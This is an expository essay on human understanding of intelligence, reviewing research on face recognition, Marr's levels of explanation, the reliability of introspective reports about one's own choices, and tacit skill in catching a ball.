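# Human understanding of intelligence: what having a mind does and does not teach us about minds

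## What it could mean to understand intelligence

Human understanding of intelligence is what people know about the abilities that let them learn, reason and solve problems. Some of that knowledge may come from having a mind. The rest comes from studying minds from outside, as psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists do. The two sources are easy to confuse because the people who study minds also have them. Whether an intelligent being must already know a good deal about intelligence depends on what "knowing about it" means. Psychologists have disputed the definition of intelligence for a century, but the word can serve as a loose label for whatever lets people solve varied problems.

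### Recognising a friend

A woman sees a friend across a station concourse and knows at once who it is. At least six different things could count as understanding what has just happened:

- doing it, that is, recognising the friend;
- reporting how one does it, by saying truly what one went by;
- predicting how another person will do it, for instance whether a stranger with a photograph could pick the friend out;
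- explaining the mechanism, by giving the parts and steps in eye and brain that produce the recognition;
- measuring how well people do it, so that one can compare them;
- building a machine that does it.

Any of these can be present without the others. People do the task itself very well, but only when they know the face. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants sorted 40 photographs into piles, one for each person shown. The photographs showed only two people, 20 of each. The 20 participants who knew neither face made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of them found the right answer. Participants who knew both faces sorted the photographs almost perfectly.

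People can do something almost perfectly without being able to explain how they do it. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that people know things they cannot tell. For example, he could ride a bicycle and swim, but this did not mean he could tell how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for what a person knows and shows in skilled performance but cannot state. The reverse also seems possible. Someone who is bad at recognizing faces, and relies on hair, voice and gait to identify people, may be able to list exactly which cues they use.

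Predicting how people will do at a task is also a different ability from doing it. Anyone who has read about the sorting experiment can predict, without knowing either face, that someone else who knows neither will make too many piles. Yet Ritchie, Smith and colleagues (2015) found in *Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity* that people who know a face tend to overestimate how easily people who don't know it can match photos of it.

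Psychologists have measured face matching (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) far better than they have explained it. *Understanding face matching* (2022) lists time pressure, expertise and natural changes in appearance among the factors researchers have studied, but reports comparatively little progress towards a theory of how people do the task. *Decoding face recognition abilities in the human brain* (2024) is a more striking case. It describes a statistical method that could distinguish super-recognisers (people with exceptional ability to recognise faces) from typical recognisers with up to 80% accuracy, using one second of a person's brain activity. Yet the paper calls the neural mechanisms behind the ability elusive, although it looks for them by comparing the recordings with artificial models of vision and of meaning. It is also possible to explain an ability without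 measuring it. A full account of how one person's brain recognises faces would not show whether that person is better at it than others, because that requires testing them and comparing their results with other people's.

Measuring is also less simple than it sounds, because what we call one ability may be several. Researchers usually check this with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, a person's score on one test fixes their score on the other. At 0, one score is no help in guessing the other, and below 0, high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Kramer and Tree (2023), in *Investigating people's metacognitive insight into their own face abilities*, report that two standard tests of face matching correlate at only about .45. Within a single test, skill at seeing that two pictures show the same person correlates at only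 about .11 with skill at seeing that they show different people, so being "good with faces" may involve several abilities.

Building a machine requires measurement but not much explanation. Engineers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested face recognition programs using 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. According to NIST, the US standards institute that ran the test, the best programs searched a gallery of 12 million people with an error rate below 0.2% when the portraits were good. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported that by 2024, NEC's programs missed 0.15% of the people they should have found, at a setting that allowed one false alarm per thousand searches. Companies still compete on this benchmark,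 and SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports Idemia's claim that it ranked first in most of the benchmark's scenarios.

NIST attributed the gains to deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs on example data are correct. People can train such a network without knowing how humans recognise faces. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (Dunn, Varela and colleagues, 2025) describes these networks as at least equal to the best human performers.

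Unlike a face-recognition program, a language model can do many jobs, such as drafting a letter, answering an exam question or writing a computer program, which is why language models are so prominent in arguments about intelligence. Developers train a model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and usually train it further to follow instructions. As with face recognition, they choose the training procedure and the data, and they can build a working model without being able to say how it produces a given answer.

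### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a theorist of vision, argued in *Vision* (1982) that completely understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out the procedure.

His example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition and rule out multiplication. The procedure might be to write the prices in ordinary numerals and add from the right, carrying where necessary. The same procedure may be carried out in different materials, such as by a child with a pencil or by the transistors in the machine.

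To recognize the friend's face, one has to compute whether two views show the same person. One can try to write down conditions for this, as Marr did for the bill. Every view shows the same person as itself, the order in which two views are compared makes no difference, and if view A matches view B and B matches C, then A matches C. These conditions are true but much too weak, because any way of sorting photographs into separate piles satisfies all three, including every wrong answer that the strangers gave in the sorting experiment. The strangers did not know how far these particular faces change with light, angle and expression, or which differences mark a different person. A central theme of Marr's work on vision was the search for constraints of this kind, which are generally true of the world and strong enough to define a process.

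At the level of procedure, there are many ways to do the job. The networks that Dunn and colleagues used turn each photograph into a code for identity and compute how similar two codes are. The human procedure is only partly known. Ritchie and colleagues set out one proposal, that people match unfamiliar faces by properties of the particular picture, whereas familiarity gives them a more abstract representation that carries over to new pictures.

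Dunn and colleagues studied an earlier step, where people look. They used eye-movement records from 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers who had learned new faces, in most conditions through a small window that followed their gaze. From these records they reconstructed what had reached each person's retina, then had nine neural networks match the reconstructions to full photographs. The networks did better with the super-recognisers' reconstructions. The advantage was modest, and its confidence interval in the main comparison reached zero. When the researchers adjusted for how much of each face people had seen, the advantage was smaller but statistically clearer. So part of the super-recognisers' skill seems to be choosing where to look.

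The physical level is nerve cells in a brain and chips in a computer. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and he warned against starting with the physical one. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. We need to understand aerodynamics before the shape of the feathers makes sense.

Marr also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had for too long treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. Often the only way to find out whether such a program would cope with a new case was to run it. A procedure that works may also differ from the one humans use. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised a method for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human vision then persuaded them that the brain does not use it. Their second method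 fitted the experiments better, although both rested on the same account of what had to be computed. The modern version of this dispute is about prediction. In 2021, AI100's *How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries*, part of a Stanford-based study of AI, described researchers as divided over whether a highly accurate model that nobody quite understands is better than a less accurate one with a clear logic.

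### Does being intelligent help?

With these distinctions in hand, the idea that an intelligent being should understand intelligence breaks up into three claims.

1. Inside information: a mind has information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.
2. A working model: a mind can serve as a model of other minds, so that one predicts another person by imagining oneself in their place and reading off one's own response. Psychologists call this mental simulation.
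3. More is better: more intelligence brings better judgement about intelligence, or better theories of it.

A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Engineers can use a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel to predict how a full-sized one will behave, although the model contains no account of aerodynamics. Someone could use a mind in the same way without knowing how it works.

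The claim that people have inside information about their own minds would gain support if their reports about themselves matched independent measurements better than the guesses of an observer with the same outside evidence. It would lose support if the observer did as well, or if people sincerely gave false accounts. Experiments on introspection, which is learning about one's own mental states in a way that others can't, make comparisons of this sort. For faces, most of the evidence is about how well people perform, which is easier to know than how they do it. Kramer and Tree treat .50 as perhaps a realistic upper limit for the correlation between self-rated and tested ability. They calculate that, of the people whose self-ratings were in the top third, a correlation of .50 would put about 55% in the top third on the test, 31% in the middle and 14% at the bottom, compared with a third in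 each by chance.

Researchers describe the strength of that correlation differently. Gray, Bird and Cook (2017) titled their paper *Robust associations between the 20-item prosopagnosia index and the Cambridge Face Memory*, while Matsuyoshi and Watanabe (2020) titled theirs *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability*. The correlation falls short of 1 partly because two noisy measures cannot correlate perfectly, even if people know themselves perfectly. The maximum correlation is the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. Reliability, which is at most 1, is how consistently a measure's items agree. For one questionnaire and one matching test that Kramer and Tree consider, the maximum is √(.85 × .60), or about .71.

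Even a good correlation between self-ratings and performance would not show that people know their abilities from the inside, because they also learn about themselves from outside evidence. In one study that Kramer and Tree describe, adding seven super-recognisers to the sample raised the correlation from .36 to .50, but those seven already knew from earlier feedback that they were exceptional. The same doubt applies to *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures* (2025), in which 32 super-recognisers correctly rated their ability higher than 32 ordinary participants did.

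The working-model claim implies that people should predict others well when those others resemble them, and err toward their own response when they do not. If people rely on general knowledge about others instead, their own response should matter much less. Ritchie and colleagues tested this by asking British and Australian participants to judge pairs of photographs of minor celebrities and estimate how many of 100 other people would judge each pair correctly. Each celebrity was known in only one of the two countries, so the difficulty of the pictures themselves could not explain a difference in estimates between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Participants expected passport officers to do better on the faces that the participants themselves knew. They showed no such bias about "students in Germany", which puzzled the researchers, but in a second experiment with British participants the bias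 appeared for both German students and German passport officers. Two further experiments, with celebrities of different generations and with university staff, mostly found the same bias, though in one group of participants it fell just short of statistical significance. Overall, the results suggest that people do consult their own response, and that it misleads them when they know something the other person does not.

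In *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021) asked people to make judgements about both themselves and others. Sixty-four students, half of them Black and half White, studied a set of faces and later tried to pick them out from a larger set. Knowing the face beforehand mattered far more than sharing the person's race. The students' confidence in their own answers reflected this quite well. It was under 2 percentage points higher for faces of their own race, and their accuracy was about 3 points higher. But they expected race to make a difference of 14 points for other people, when the real difference was 4. They were roughly right about themselves but wrong about their peers, and this error looks more like a mistaken general belief about race than a projection of their own experience.

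The claim that more intelligent people understand intelligence better has to be split in two before anyone can test it, because judging ability well and having a good theory of it are different achievements. To test judgement, one would give people of higher and lower ability the same information and see whose predictions are more accurate. A difference between the groups' predictions doesn't by itself show that either group judges better. In *Dunning-Kruger effects in face perception*, Zhou and Jenkins (2020) found that high performers attributed higher accuracy to other people than low performers did, as one would expect if both groups were projecting their own ability onto others.

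Statistical methods can also create patterns that look like an answer. Kramer and Tree point out that random numbers reproduce a common chart, which divides people into quarters by test score and shows the weakest overrating themselves and the strongest underrating themselves. Random numbers also give a correlation of about −.70 when test scores are subtracted from self-ratings and the difference is plotted against the test scores, because the difference already includes the test score with a minus sign. Kramer and Tree do report one finding in favour of ability: people who score higher on face matching are better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. But this finding concerns a single skill, and Dunn and colleagues cite evidence that skill with faces is largely separate from intelligence, so it cannot be applied to intelligence without further tests.

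Intelligence should help people develop theories of intelligence, as it does with theories of tides or almost anything else. A stronger claim is that intelligence gives a special advantage when the subject is intelligence itself. Supporting that claim would require showing that able people get further with this subject than with others of similar difficulty, given similar training and data. It is hard to see how anyone would establish that two subjects are equally difficult.

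## What people can report about their own thinking

When psychology became a laboratory science in the late nineteenth century, introspection was its main method of observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilhelm Wundt reportedly gave no credit to the reports of people with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. But even trained observers disagreed, for instance about whether people can think without mental imagery, and both sides could appeal only to introspection. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes how that dispute ended in a standoff, and psychologists largely gave up the method in the 1920s.

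Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, questioned whether people can reliably explain why they did something. A person asked "Why did you do that?" may answer by introspecting. They may also infer the answer, much as a friend would, from what they did and what usually makes people do such things. Or they may confabulate, which means sincerely giving a false account without realizing they made it up. A confabulation is often a mistaken inference that the person didn't notice making.

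Some of the clearest confabulations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to the half of one patient's brain that controls speech and a snow scene to the other half, then asked the patient to pick matching pictures. The patient's right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a snow shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of the brain that produced this explanation had no information about the snow.

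### The case against introspective access

Nisbett and Wilson argued that healthy people do something similar all the time. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People often miss what influenced them, and name influences that had no effect.
2. Their explanations closely match the guesses of outside observers who know only the outline of the situation.
3. So people explain themselves by applying shared theories about what causes behaviour, and not by observing the process that produced it.

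Their best-known evidence for the first premise comes from a study in a shop, presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the stockings.

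People also made the opposite mistake, citing influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the extract's impact. In another study, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

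The researchers looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, so these studies were not a fair sample of everyday life. They admitted this, and added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

The main evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during her interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant in four ways and then said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read any file answered general questions instead, such as how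 much a person's good looks would affect their liking for that person. The correlations were as follows.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants correctly reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but observers did just as well, and their guesses had a correlation of .98 with the real effects. Neither group was accurate about the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the difference to culture. Everyone knows that a good academic record is supposed to indicate intelligence, so anyone who applies that rule will be right. People have no such rule about how expecting to meet someone affects their view of how flexible she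 is, although it did affect the participants' views. Nisbett and Wilson held that a correct report showed awareness of an influence only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess.

Matching answers do not prove that participants and observers drew on the same source. Someone who remembers how they walked home and a friend who works out the route from a map may name the same streets. Both groups were right about intelligence, so participants could have been introspecting while observers were theorising. The shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source, because a person who had observed the real process should not make the same errors as someone who could not.

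Nisbett and Wilson claimed that whatever access people have to these processes is not good enough to produce accurate answers about influences, even seconds or minutes later. They did not claim to have shown that people could never be accurate. They said that testing whether people could be would require interrupting a process as it happened, after warning people to attend to it and coaching them in how to do so.

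### What the participants could have known

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objecting to the statistics and to what the researchers expected participants to know. In most of these experiments, each participant saw only one version of the materials, but the effect appeared only when the researchers compared groups, which participants could not do.

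In one of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight word pairs, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the intended answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked students why they had given that answer, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% would have said Tide anyway, about half of the students who said it after learning the pair did not need the prompt. Their explanation may have been correct, but nobody can tell which students they were.

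Nisbett and Wilson partly answered this. When they asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of students said the pairs had probably had an effect. For each word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had really been influenced. If students could tell, this ratio should be near 100% for every word. It ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more students reported one than the researchers estimated had been influenced. That is hard to explain if students were detecting the influence, even imperfectly.

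In the stocking study, each shopper saw one arrangement and chose once. To know that position had affected her choice, she would need to know which pair she would have chosen in a different order. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. But the pairs were identical, so a shopper who said hers had a better knit was wrong about the stockings, regardless of how well she knew her own mind.

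The correlations in the table are also very imprecise. Each compares five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail in the file. By the standard formula, a correlation of .14 from five points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.85 to .91, which is compatible with either no insight or a great deal of it. And we can't tell from averages whether any particular participant knew what had influenced her.

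*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes the more basic objection that researchers who use the stocking study against introspection have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself. The position of the stockings affects the decision but is not part of deciding. For example, Nisbett and Wilson guessed that a habit of shopping around may have led shoppers to hold off choosing the first pairs they saw. A shopper who did this could truthfully report that she had looked along the row, seen no reason to prefer any pair and taken one of the last, without knowing that this favoured the right-hand side.

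The article also argues that researchers have confused introspection about a decision with other mechanisms, such as reasoning about it or looking back on it. The shoppers explained their choices after making them, so their mistakes could come from one of those mechanisms instead. Both distinctions seem fair, and they narrow what the study can show, but they do not show that the shoppers knew how they decided. They also give little reason to trust ordinary explanations, because people who ask "Why did you choose that one?" usually want to know the cause, and the shoppers got the cause wrong.

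### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided some of these problems in an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then put the chosen photograph in front of the participants, hid the other one, and on some trials asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as the chosen one. Participants noticed the switch only 28% of the time.

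When participants missed the switch, they often explained a choice they had not made. In 13% of the undetected switches, the explanation cited specific features that the rejected face had and the chosen one lacked. One man said he had chosen the face in front of him "because I love blondes", when he had picked a woman with dark hair. The 13% counts only explanations that the researchers could prove wrong in this way, so it excludes remarks that might fit either face, such as one about a nice smile.

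Johansson and colleagues also compared what people said about switched faces with what they said about faces they had really chosen, and found no systematic differences. One might expect a difference if people used introspection to explain their real choices and made up the other explanations. This is what one would expect if people make up many of their ordinary explanations too.

The experiment shows that a fluent and sincere explanation is no evidence that the speaker has access to the real reason, but it does not prove that people lack such access. Participants were looking at a photograph while they explained their choice, so they could easily answer by describing it. Those who missed the switch had also failed to remember which face they chose. A man might know when he chose that he preferred the dark-haired woman's eyes, and then forget the reason along with the face.

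### When verbal reports are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) used a theory of memory to explain when to trust what people say about their own thinking. In their theory, whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time. People can report its contents directly. They can retrieve some of what they attended to earlier from long-term memory, but with gaps and errors. They cannot remember something they never attended to, so if they are asked about it, they have to infer an answer.

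This theory explains why many reports are inaccurate without implying that all are. If a shopper never attended to the position of the stockings, she had no memory of how it affected her choice. Ericsson and Simon accepted that the people in these experiments were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced them. They objected to equating such answers with thinking aloud, in which people say what is on their minds while working on a task.

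The timing of a report matters because the contents of short-term memory disappear within seconds if a person has to do something else, such as repeatedly subtracting 7 from a number. The form of the question matters too. Suppose a researcher asks someone who has just solved a puzzle whether they used subgoals, meaning smaller problems solved on the way to the answer. A "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering what they did. If the person immediately names particular subgoals that fit the puzzle and the moves they made, it is hard to see how they could do so without remembering them.

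Ericsson and Simon also reviewed experiments in which the experimenter rewards people for certain answers without telling them the rule. Early studies suggested that people learned the rule without being aware of it, but some questioned people only after further trials and asked vague questions, such as what they thought the experiment was about. In a study by DeNike, participants wrote down their thoughts during the task, and their behaviour changed on the same trial in which they first wrote down the correct rule. An observer could not have guessed that timing from general knowledge, so the participants' notes are a good example of inside information.

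The two sides drew different lessons from a puzzle that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who said it came in a single step did not. In their view, a thought that leads straight to recognising the answer may pass through short-term memory too briefly for people to report it.

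This fits their theory, but the theory doesn't explain another of Maier's findings. He also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the one that worked. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the working one had. So people can remember seeing a hint and still be wrong about whether it helped.

### Testing reports against people's own choices

To find out whether people know how they decide, researchers need a record of how each person actually decided. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained one by having each participant make 100 choices. In two of their studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one film they had picked. A table described each pair of options by nine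 attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to report it.

The standard model of such choices gives every option a total value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on one attribute, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each w is a weight for how much the person cares about that attribute, and is negative if they want less of it. A person following the model picks the option with the higher total. But people often simplify, and the researchers allowed for three common shortcuts:

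- choosing on a single attribute and ignoring the rest;
- giving equal weight to every attribute that matters;
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much.

These shortcuts can lead to different choices even when a person's priorities stay the same. Suppose someone choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.395 for A and 0.405 for B, so the person takes B. Someone who chooses on size alone takes A. Someone who gives the two attributes equal weight takes B. Someone who considers only which home is better on each attribute gives A the full 0.75 for size and B the full 0.20 for the kitchen, and so takes A.

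One choice like this reveals little, so Morris and colleagues used 100 choices to find the weights and the method that best fitted each person. They had first checked that their procedure could recover the correct weights and method from the choices of simulated decision-makers. Only about 40% of participants used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

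After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it described what they had done. The researchers then calculated, for each person, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices. This correlation averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, so they could report accurately just by naming it, which is easily done. When people who had used only one attribute were excluded, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

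Participants were worse at reporting their method. There were six possible methods, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of participants reported exactly the right method, and 47% did so for films.

The researchers then ran the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all the choices of one original participant and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with extra pay for accuracy. Observers did fairly well on weights, with average correlations of about .63 for homes and .32 for films. The people who had made the choices did better, at .80 and .57, even without extra pay for accuracy. They were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the right method.

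This is stronger evidence than the experiment with the job applicant, because it compares each person's report with that person's own choices instead of comparing group averages. It is good evidence that people have some inside information about how they choose, though it is less clear what that information is. A renter might know from past experience that she hates small homes, and work out her weights from that. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They also found that observers similar in age, race and background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers. But two people with similar backgrounds may have different ideas about homes, so this second test is not very strong.

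Participants also knew which parts of the table they had looked at, and observers did not. Nisbett and Wilson had always accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, and of their sensations, feelings and plans, but they called this knowledge of content, not knowledge of process. Someone who reads only the row for size knows something important about how she is choosing, so it is unclear how well the two can be separated here. The results also fit Ericsson and Simon's theory, since people had to attend to the attributes to use them.

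Experts in decision-making underestimated how accurately people would report their weights. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 experts, who predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of .32. But the experts were almost exactly right about methods, predicting that 36% of participants would report theirs correctly.

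People's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. A test of reasoning ability did not reliably predict who would be accurate, and neither did questionnaires about how reflective or insightful people considered themselves. This suggests that feeling you understand your own choices is a weak guide to whether you do.

The choices were artificial, which may have helped people notice what influenced them. Flats and films do not usually come with a table of nine scores, and people may be worse at noticing the influence of factors that nobody has listed for them. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that their results apply to every kind of decision.

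### Which processes people report well and badly

People are best at reporting what they deliberately attend to while thinking, such as the rule they are trying out or the features they are comparing. Sackur cites experiments in which people could also report how they were rehearsing items to remember them, and where their attention went as they searched a display. The most successful research of this type is about confidence. People can often judge how likely it is that a decision they just made is correct, and some can do this when matching faces.

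In almost all the studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, the weights these professionals said they gave to evidence corresponded at least partly to the weights in their actual judgements. Nisbett and Wilson did not attribute this to introspection, because professionals learn explicit rules about what should count and may be repeating them. That explanation fits the renters less well, since nobody had taught them how much weight to give a kitchen.

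People are bad at reporting how they perceive and remember things. If you ask someone their mother's maiden name, they answer at once but usually cannot say how they remembered it. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he could not say how he had remembered that. People also recognise a friend without usually being able to say how.

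People can lose the ability to report a thought process as they practice it. In a study that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned pairs of items that they could connect through a linking item from an earlier list. Most reported using such links. When another group went through the list ten more times after learning it, significantly fewer reported using them, which suggests that they no longer needed the link. This may be one reason skilled people often cannot explain what they do.

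People find the influence of circumstances especially hard to report when it seems irrelevant or unflattering. Bibb Latané and John Darley found repeatedly that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the two researchers asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and participants always denied that the other people had affected them. People who had only heard about the experiments also wrongly predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

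People can even fail to notice that their opinion has changed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students joined a discussion in which a student secretly working with the researchers argued against their view. Most of those who had supported busing now opposed it. When the researchers asked these students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers, the students on average remembered having opposed busing all along. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their earlier views accurately.

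A single decision can involve both things people report well and things they report badly. A renter may be right that she cared most about size but not know that the order in which she saw the flats affected her choice. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Sackur considers it an open question whether knowing about simple mental steps, such as where one's attention went, is continuous with the broader self-knowledge that social psychologists study.

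## Skills that people have but cannot explain

People are often least able to explain the skills they have practised longest. The American football player Walter Payton, quoted on the philosophy site Minds Online, said of his moves on the field, "I don't know why I did something. I just did it."

Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with Gilbert Ryle's idea of knowing how. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He rejected the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult rules badly, for example by picking one that doesn't fit the situation. If consulting them well required a second rule for picking the first, the person would need a third rule for picking the second, and so on, and would never act.

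Ryle's argument shows that people must be able to do some things without first consulting a rule. It doesn't show that they can't explain how they do them. A mechanic who knows how to change a tyre can list every step, so she has know-how without much tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought that knowledge of facts also had a tacit side.

Philosophers and neuroscientists still argue about how much skill depends on facts. The patient known as HM lost the ability to retain new facts after brain surgery, but he could improve at motor tasks and keep the improvement. Many researchers concluded that skill doesn't need factual knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013) disputes this, on the grounds that people can make a movement more precise without knowing facts, but need such knowledge to choose the right movement. If so, people may be able to explain some parts of a skill but not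 others. A tennis player, for example, may be able to explain why she came to the net but not how she angled the racket.

### Catching a ball

To show that knowledge is tacit, researchers have to know what guides a skill and then find that skilled people can't report it. Nobody knows well enough what guides most skills. Catching a ball thrown straight towards you is an exception, which is why Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) used it in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*.

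What matters is the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal as she watches the ball. Suppose the ball leaves the thrower's hand at her eye level, moves towards her at a steady horizontal speed u, and takes a time T to come back down to eye level. Ignoring air resistance, its height above eye level at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If she is standing where it will come down, its horizontal distance from her is u(T − t). The tangent of the gaze angle α is the height divided by the distance, so T − t cancels out:

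tan α = gt / 2u

The tangent grows at a constant rate, so the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly, until the ball arrives. The angle rises even while the ball is falling, because the ball is also getting closer. The table shows the angle for a ball that travels 20 metres in two seconds, taking g as 10 metres per second squared.

| Time since the throw | Catcher 15 m away | Catcher 20 m away | Catcher 25 m away |
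|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21° | 14° | 11° |
| 1.0 s (ball at its highest) | 45° | 27° | 18° |
| 1.5 s | 90° (overhead) | 37° | 21° |
| 2.0 s | ball has gone past | 45° (caught) | 0° |

A catcher who is too close sees the angle rise faster and faster, while one who is too far back sees it rise and then fall. According to Reed and colleagues, these patterns hold at any throwing speed, with or without air resistance.

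Fielders run at whatever speed keeps the angle at which they look up at the ball rising at a decreasing rate. If a fielder is running forward and the angle starts to fall, the ball will drop in front of her, so she speeds up. If the angle starts to rise faster and faster, the ball will go over her head, so she slows down. She never needs to work out where the ball will land, and if she can run fast enough, she gets there when it does. In earlier studies of people running to catch balls, this account explained 99% of the variation in the data.

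Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people, all of whom considered themselves better than average at ball games, how they would know whether to move. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student trying to derive the answer on the spot, and his theory of how people use the angle was wrong. Some of the others credited "experience" but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, then ran forward if that point was nearer the thrower and back if it was nearer to them. But fielders start running the right way before the ball reaches its highest point, and someone facing the ball can't tell when it gets there, because their gaze keeps rising smoothly.

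The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked them to imagine five throws, from one that fell short to one that flew over their heads. The students described the change in angle accurately for four of the throws, with average scores of up to 98%, but for a ball caught at eye level the average was 28%. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this as about the answers they got right, and those who played at university or regional level did no better than the others.

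Even the correct answers may not have come from experience of catching balls. People seem to picture the throw from the side and assume that their gaze follows the ball up and down, which happens to be true of a ball that falls short. Correct answers in the job-applicant experiment may likewise have come from a shared theory.

In the last experiment, nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze. After each throw, they picked one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Video showed that on the catch nearest to eye level, everyone's gaze had risen throughout. One student chose the right description. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

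"Up then constant" is a reasonable description of an angle that rises more and more slowly, so I would not count those six as badly wrong.

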